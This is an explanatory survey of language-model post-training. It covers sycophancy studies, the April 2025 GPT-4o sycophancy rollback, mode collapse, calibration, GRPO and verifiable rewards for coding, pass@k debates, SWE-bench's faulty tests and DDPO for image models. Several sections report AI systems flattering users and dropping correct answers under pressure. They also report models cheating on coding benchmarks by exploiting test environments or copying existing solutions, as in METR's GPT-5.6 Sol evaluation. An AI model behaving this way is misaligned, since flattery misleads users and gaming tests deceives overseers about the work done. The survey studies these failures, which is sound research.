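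OpenAI's announcement listed several of ChatGPT's faults. The model sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or made no sense. Training it to be more cautious was not a simple fix, because it then declined questions it could have answered. It could claim not to know something, then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question. When a question was ambiguous, it usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking, and it sometimes followed harmful instructions. It was also wordy and kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. OpenAI blamed the wordiness on over-optimization and on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

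ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives 500 million for April 2025, and the reported figure for September 2026 is 1.2 billion.

### Pretraining, preferences and the chat window

OpenAI's announcement had no comparison separating the effects of pretraining, preference training and the chat window, so the evidence has to come from other models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to released assistants. All the training after pretraining changed accuracy by only a few points on three of four multiple-choice tests, and by up to 17 points on the fourth, TruthfulQA. Most of the knowledge these tests measure therefore comes from pretraining.

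Preference training mainly makes the model's existing knowledge easier to use. OpenAI's contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size, although supervised fine-tuning accounted for some of the improvement.

The chat window probably explains much of ChatGPT's sudden popularity. Programmers had been using InstructGPT models since January 2022, with far less public response. According to Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, OpenAI's staff expected little from the release and saw ChatGPT as a more polished version of two-year-old technology. But the free chat window arrived together with the new dialogue training, so we can't tell from user numbers how much each contributed.

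### Sycophancy in five assistants

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

In one test, the researchers replied to the assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another, the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer along with the question, which reduced accuracy by up to 27%. Assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

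Sharma and colleagues tested whether human choices encourage this, using 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness data that Anthropic had collected for its first assistant. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a statistical model used the features to predict which response the worker had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

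The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic response above a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic responses, because the researchers had picked each of them from 4,096 samples with a similar reward model, while the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the error, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time.

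Agreement is also often appropriate, because many users are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

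The gap was often, but not always, largest where the user was right. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Whether human feedback rewards flattery therefore depends heavily on who gives it and what they are asked to judge.

### How a reward amplifies agreement

A weak preference in the data can still have a strong effect on the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Suppose a user holds a false belief and the base model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its responses. If training changes the model only slightly, their result gives the change in that share as approximately

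$$\Delta p \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty and the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards for responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user. With $\beta = 1$, $p = 0.2$ and a reward gap of 0.5, the share rises from 20% to about 28%. If the base model agrees only 1% of the time, the same gap adds just half a point, so a model that is sure of the facts has some protection. Under stronger optimization the averages are no longer enough, because a few agreeable responses with very high scores can dominate the result.

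Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in public reward models. For each question with a false suggestion from the user, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The responses that agreed had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As the number of samples grew, picking the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

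The direction of the effect thus varies from question to question, which fits the mixed results for Claude 2. Sharma and colleagues found that the model was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy increased during that training.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large pretrained models tended to agree with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased this tendency nor removed it. Later studies disagreed about where sycophancy begins, and Yao and colleagues argue that those studies measured two different behaviours.

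All four base models in the main experiments gave weight to claims in the prompt, and they gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. After later training, the models mostly still favored the professor. But when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. The released assistants abandoned more than half of the answers they had little confidence in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in.

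Preference training did not always cause the second behaviour. In the Tülu 3 models, the behaviour was worst after supervised fine-tuning and was reduced by DPO, a form of preference training, while in the OLMo 2 models it increased at every training stage.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three sets of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Tülu 3. The table gives the average percentage of sycophantic responses across the three sets.

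| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Flatters or fails to challenge someone who asks for advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in agreement with users' opinions, came from a stage that rewarded OLMo 3 for verifiably correct answers. The cause is unclear, since that stage did not reward agreement.

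The first row seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, whose base models rarely gave in, probably because Yang and colleagues put more pressure on the models, with objections that escalated to arguments and citations. A base model may well treat those as evidence, which a bare objection lacks. Base models are also harder to grade because they write many malformed responses.

The title *Don't Blame The Preferences* claims more than this evidence can support. Frontier models that had been through preference training wrote much of the supervised data, so the smaller models may have picked up the effects of that training by imitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out. The results do show that a developer can produce a sycophantic assistant before the preference stage.

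### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trained GPT-4o with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

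An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering response scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and ratings have 0.2, the flattering response scores 0.4 points lower overall. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favour it.

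Thumbs-up data is the main suspected cause, but OpenAI did not prove this. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. It did not publish a test that removed the changes one at a time. It had seen cases where a user's stored memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested something similar on 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

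The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the launch, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged.

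By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

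Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Ryan Lowe, who had worked at OpenAI, was more critical of the training method, arguing in comments reprinted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* that any use of thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Both were responding to OpenAI's own description of the training, so there is no independent check on which reward caused the damage.

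### Less varied answers

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several studies that found this, including a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a summarization experiment in which RLHF with PPO reduced measured variety in wording and meaning, both among responses to the same prompt and across different prompts.

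One explanation is that, as with InstructGPT, a single reward model favours the majority's preference. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer answer A to answer B. With a Bradley-Terry reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy has the odds

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the original model gives both answers equally often and 60% of people prefer A, the trained model matches that split only at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favor of A are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that this can hurt problem-solving as well as style. If a geometry problem needs coordinates and the model nearly always tries another method, further attempts won't help much.

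Training can reduce variety even among answers that earn equal rewards. Suppose a model gives one good answer with probability 0.6, another good answer with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.1. Good answers earn 1 and bad ones 0, so the average reward is 0.9. In the basic policy gradient update, the first answer's score rises by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the second's by only 0.03, because the model samples the first more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the loss of variety to this kind of feedback and proposes correcting it by scaling with the inverse of an answer's probability.

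Preference training is only one of the stages that can reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two related models, one of which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both went through the same three stages after pretraining but lost variety at different stages, apparently because their supervised data differed in breadth. The trained models still varied their wording but expressed much the same content, so a user who compares two answers by their phrasing may overestimate how different they are.

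### Confidence and accuracy

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%. Yao and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, among other studies, as evidence that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training makes them less so.

Their own measurements support this. In the released assistants, the median probability of the chosen answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above the assistants' accuracy. Training after pretraining multiplied the chosen answer's log-odds lead over the runner-up by between two and twenty. If a base model gives two options 60% and 40%, multiplying the lead by five raises the first to 88%, but the chosen answer stays the same, so accuracy does not improve.

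The formula for variety offers an explanation, because raising the odds to a high power also increases the probability of the answer that was already most likely. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that this is why models trained with RLHF or DPO tend to be confident whether or not they are right. Supervised fine-tuning also contributes, since the lead in the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models had already grown at that stage.

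Overconfidence can also hide sycophancy. When a model favors its own answer more strongly over the alternatives, an answer suggested by the user changes its choice less often, even if the model gives the suggestion as much weight as before. Its wrong answers also become harder to correct.

### Changing the data and the reward

None of these effects is an inevitable result of training on preferences. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model less sycophantic without retraining it by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. When they used this version to pick the best responses, the results were consistently less sycophantic.

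The instructions given to an automatic judge matter in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Llama model on scores from a language model that followed a written grading guide. They chose values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make the judge reward flattery. Guides that emphasised these values produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than guides that played them down, a modest effect given how the values were chosen. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

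Shapira and colleagues proposed deducting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They proved that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the resulting model as little as possible. They did not train a model with this method. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's errors as it exploits those of a reward model.

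*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* reports that a modified training objective produced more diverse answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models vary their answers too much for the task, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low.

Released assistants differ widely in how readily they give up a correct answer when a user objects. When the user also named another answer, the OLMo 2 models gave up all of their most firmly held correct answers, while Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up about a quarter. Yao and colleagues wanted a model to keep a firmly held answer under a bare objection, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and give way more easily when it was unsure. None of the 13 models they tested did all three, but each behaviour appeared in at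 least some of them.

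## Coding models rewarded for passing tests

The user ratings behind GPT-4o's sycophantic update measured what people liked. For code, developers can use a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because a computer can run a program against unit tests and record whether it passes. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it through a fixed checking procedure that returns 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise.

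This reward takes little effort to compute, so a model can learn from far more of its own attempts than people could judge. It is also harder to exploit than a reward model, but it misses errors that the tests don't check for. If the tests for a sorting function contain only positive numbers, a program that mishandles negative ones still gets the full reward.

### From choosing programs to rewarding them

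Codex could solve many more problems in 100 attempts than in one, and DeepMind took repeated sampling much further with AlphaCode, which it announced in February 2022. According to *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022), DeepMind trained AlphaCode on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub and then fine-tuned it on problems from programming contests. AlphaCode generated a huge number of programs for each new problem, and DeepMind filtered and clustered them down to a small set. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that it performed about as well as the median competitor on the contest site Codeforces. Filtering didn't change the model, so AlphaCode needed as many samples for the next problem.

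*CodeRL*, published in July 2022, trained a model to write programs through reinforcement learning, using unit test results as the reward. It subtracted a baseline from the reward, as in the basic policy gradient. A second network, called a critic, learned to predict errors and supplied intermediate rewards. This gave the model more detailed feedback than a single pass or fail, but it also meant relying again on a learned model that could be wrong.

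The approach became prominent with reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before they answer. Yue and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as one of the first large-scale uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 as the first model with downloadable parameters to match or surpass it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model without supervised fine-tuning. It rewarded only correct results, which a program checked by comparing answers or running code, and the right format, which separated the reasoning from the answer. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying it avoided a reward model because large-scale training might exploit such a model's errors. The contributor list in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang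 and colleagues, 2025) credits two researchers with showing that rewarding only the outcome led the model to develop long chains of reasoning.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. The first was a small round of supervised fine-tuning. The second was GRPO with rule-based rewards, including one for keeping to a single language. In the third, DeepSeek had the model generate many answers, then fine-tuned on the best of them together with other data, about 800,000 samples in all. The fourth was another round of GRPO, which added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, qualities that unit tests cannot measure.

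### GRPO step by step

PPO uses a value network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO gets that estimate from other attempts at the same problem. The model writes a group of $G$ programs, the tests give each one a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each program:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model writes eight programs and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. A passing program has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a failing one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a program gets that program's advantage. The update uses PPO's clipped ratio and makes the tokens of the two passing programs more probable and those of the six failing ones less probable. Developers can add a KL penalty, though some leave it out.

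Rarer results get advantages further from zero. If one program in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. If seven pass, each gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65.

When all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 7.7% chance of at least one success in a group of eight, and at 0.1% the chance is 0.8%. Larger groups make a success more likely but require more computation. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces groups that all pass or all fail with new ones, and Yue and colleagues found that it needed three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms.

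### The rewards behind Copilot

GitHub now trains some of Copilot's models by reinforcement learning too, but it relies heavily on rewards other than unit tests. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how it trained the model that completes code at the cursor. GitHub trained the model on code from nearly 10 million repositories, fine-tuned it to fill gaps between existing lines, and then rewarded it for quality (including whether the code compiled), relevance and helpfulness. An early version learned to write longer completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary. GitHub's next steps included better rewards for code that builds successfully and passes tests.

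Another Copilot model predicts the programmer's next edit. GitHub found that supervised fine-tuning could teach it what good edits look like, but not explicitly which edits were bad. Fine-tuning also required examples with a known next edit. For reinforcement learning, GitHub used a large reasoning model to judge edits against written criteria, which is closer to Constitutional AI than to running tests. GitHub kept updating the criteria as it found new kinds of unhelpful edits.

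A later extension, which suggests edits far from the cursor, was trained with a verifiable reward. In *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026) explain that the first version, trained only by imitation, increased the amount of code people wrote with edit suggestions by 23%, but users rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. The developers then rewarded the model for predicting where programmers had moved their cursors and penalized unnecessary jumps. Rejections fell, and the amount of code written with suggestions rose further. The reward measures agreement with what a programmer did next, which may not have been a good edit.

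### Training an agent over many steps

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It issues a command, receives the output and chooses the next command. Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The agent searches the project for the date code, reads the file, edits a line and runs the existing tests. One now fails because another function relied on the old behaviour. The agent reads the error message, repairs that function, runs the tests again and submits its changes. Tests it has not seen then determine the reward. With GRPO, the developers run the episode several times, each in a fresh copy of the project, and compare the results.

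Scoring a single completion is much simpler, because the model writes a program and receives a reward without any chance to correct it. An agent's input also includes the results of its actions, so it can learn to recover from mistakes. Training adjusts the probabilities of the commands and text the agent wrote, but not those of the file contents and error messages it received. Gato's loss similarly excluded camera images.

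Long episodes make it harder to work out which actions deserve the reward. If an agent issues 40 commands and passes the tests, basic GRPO gives all 40 the same positive advantage, even if the twelfth was a bad edit that the agent later undid. Over many episodes, bad edits should appear more often in failures than in successes, but learning from that difference takes a lot of data. CodeRL's critic addressed a small version of this problem.

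### Sharpening or new abilities

A model that passes more tests after training may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, or it may be solving new ones. Researchers call the first effect sharpening. The second, unlocking, is a gain on problems the base model never solved in a stated number of samples.

Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k at large values of $k$. If training only sharpens, the base model should catch up when both models get enough attempts. They compared base and trained models on mathematics (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion), code and questions about pictures. The trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but as $k$ rose to the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

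In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO training steps | Solved with one sample (pass@1) | Solved within 256 samples (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They found the same pattern in code when they tested Coder-R1, a public model that other researchers had trained from a Qwen model on 12,000 contest problems. Of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The base model also solved 19 of the 20 problems that the trained model solved.

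With hundreds of attempts, a model could guess the answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model solved, at least one sample had correct reasoning. A program is much less likely to pass a set of unit tests by guesswork. The researchers also made the trained model's output as random as the base model's, but it still fell behind the base model at large $k$. A model fine-tuned to imitate the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model at every $k$.

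The paper's results are more mixed than its conclusion. After a short training run, three of the six algorithms tested were marginally ahead of the base model at pass@256 on the 821 problems, and all six were slightly ahead on an easier test. The loss became clear only with longer training.

In reply, Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the result came from too little training. Their evidence was ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that they trained for longer than usual. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested ProRL and eight other public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used.

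Yang first found that the evidence on both sides was weaker than it looked. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of $k$ use the same samples, so two curves can cross by chance and then stay crossed. At the usual limits on response length, only one of the nine models passed a proper statistical test for an early gain followed by a later loss, and it passed narrowly. None passed after a correction for testing several models. The length limit also distorted the comparison, because an unfinished response counts as wrong. An 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's responses but only 2.0% of ProRL's.

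Yang then tested the models on 1,060 competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. ProRL did fall behind its base model, somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. Another model of the same size also fell behind, while two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss. Longer training had therefore not removed the effect for ProRL, but Yue and colleagues' finding did not hold for every model.

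The explanation involves a small group of problems. On two of them, the base model succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts each. ProRL, the trained model, succeeded in 105 of 128 attempts on one and in none on the other. Training improved results on most hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Even when Yang gave it the beginning of a correct solution, it usually failed to solve the problem.

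An example with invented numbers shows how this can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, so it has a 92% chance of solving each within 256 attempts. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 3% and lowers it on the second to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to about 1.5%. The chance of solving the first problem within 256 attempts rises to almost 100%, but the chance of solving the second falls to 2.5%, so average pass@256 drops from 92% to 51%.

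The training procedure affects the outcome. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning sharpened a model already fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, but improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that pass@1024 in a trillion-parameter model rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising.

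*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method for dealing with groups in which every attempt fails. The method finds problems at or beyond the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Since a teacher supplied some of the new reasoning, the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model can add abilities.

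Opposite results have also led researchers to conclude that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do. *What Broke & Why* (2026) bases this conclusion on a Qwen3 model whose pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3% while its pass@1 rose by 2.1 points. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, base it on a small OLMo 2 model whose pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They correctly argue that the base model could already solve almost everything, but researchers who think reinforcement learning adds new abilities are the ones who predict a rise at large $k$.

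### Agents and the limits of pass@k

Most of these experiments score a single response. Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many steps with feedback from an environment might produce new abilities. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this on an agent that searches for information, a simpler task than programming. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions and gave each model 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt.

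On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. If each of those six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without a search tool, the trained model gained three and lost three, so some turnover is noise. The evidence that training with rewards works better than imitation is stronger. A model fine-tuned on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions solved 73. The model trained with rewards solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and missed one that the imitation model solved.

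*KARL* (2026), a paper on another agent that searches for knowledge, reports that the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. The trained model needed far fewer attempts, but 16 are too few to show that the base model could not have found the same solutions with more.

No finite number of attempts can settle that question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large $k$, even random tokens would form a correct answer. Pass@k can show whether a developer could get the same results by sampling the base model many times and checking the samples, but not whether a problem is impossible for a model or whether two models solve it in the same way.

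Sharpening can also bring long tasks within practical reach. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but in any realistic pass@k test the model would appear to have gained the ability to do the whole task. Zhai and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this, since their agent mostly shifted towards strategies it already used and got better at combining the information it found. The distinction between sharpening and new ability may therefore matter less for coding agents, whose tasks consist of many small steps, than for a model giving a single mathematics answer.

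### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

The best-known measure of coding agents is SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the description of an issue and the project's code from before developers resolved the issue. The grader then runs tests that the original code fails and a correct solution should pass, along with tests that check that everything else still works. When researchers introduced the benchmark in 2023, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

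In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers had reviewed. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%. Agents had gone from almost never fixing such bugs to usually fixing them, although the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the later set leaves out many unclear or unfair tasks and agents had better tools by then.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that month. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

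The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because a model struggled with them, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. If no model could solve those tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, so the benchmark had little room left to distinguish the best models. OpenAI also found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce original fixes or task details from memory, which means they had seen some of the tasks in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

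OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice as well. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones, which is possible because some tests accept incomplete fixes. Other tests are so strict that they reject correct fixes.

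The same flaws can do more damage in training than in a benchmark. A test that is too strict gives a correct program a reward of 0, so GRPO makes that program less probable. A test that is too weak rewards an incomplete fix, so the model learns to leave fixes incomplete.

### Cheating and time horizons

A model can also pass a test without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a solution it was not supposed to have. If the reward depends only on the result, this cheating receives the same reward as honest work, so training may reinforce it, much as models in earlier training learned to exploit errors in reward models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied existing solutions.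 Evaluators now restrict agents' access and review their attempts, but stricter grading only helps with the cheating it detects.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can affect a score. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures task length by how long a skilled person takes. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and calculated the time horizon in three ways.

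| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

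## Image generators trained with a reward

Developers can reward a coding model for passing unit tests, but no equally clear test exists for whether a picture is good. Since 2023, researchers have rewarded image generators with scores from networks that predict people's ratings, detect objects or read text. They first had to adapt reinforcement learning to models that make a picture by removing noise.

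### Each denoising step as an action

A policy gradient needs the probability of each output, which is easy to compute for a language model. It can't be computed exactly for a diffusion model, because the model can reach the same picture through too many sequences of noisier pictures to add up all their probabilities.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by treating every denoising step as a separate action. They called their method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). The situation consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the action is the next, slightly less noisy picture. The sampler draws that picture from a normal distribution with a fixed spread and a mean that comes from the network, so its probability is simple to compute. Only the finished picture earns a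 reward. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_0, c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right],$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ is the picture with $t$ steps to go and $r(x_0, c)$ is the reward for the finished picture. All the steps share this reward, just as GRPO gives every token in a program the same advantage.

Suppose that in one step the network predicts a mean of 0.40 for some value in the picture, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sampler draws 0.50. If the finished picture scores one unit above average, the update moves the mean towards 0.50. With a step size of 0.002, and treating the mean as directly adjustable, the new mean is 0.42. If the picture scores one unit below average, the new mean is 0.38.

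Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way, with 50 denoising steps per picture and 256 new pictures per round. They adjusted each reward by the average and spread of earlier rewards for the same prompt, so the model learned which pictures were good for a prompt rather than which prompts were easy. They set PPO's clipping limit to 0.0001, far tighter than the 0.2 OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

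A simpler alternative is to generate pictures and train on them with the ordinary denoising loss, giving more weight to the better ones. DDPO reached higher rewards than two versions of this method in all three tests, using the same number of scored pictures.

### What can score a picture

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently developed a similar method in *DPOK*, using a reward learned from human judgements. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later rewarded pictures in *Flow-GRPO* for containing the right objects and text.

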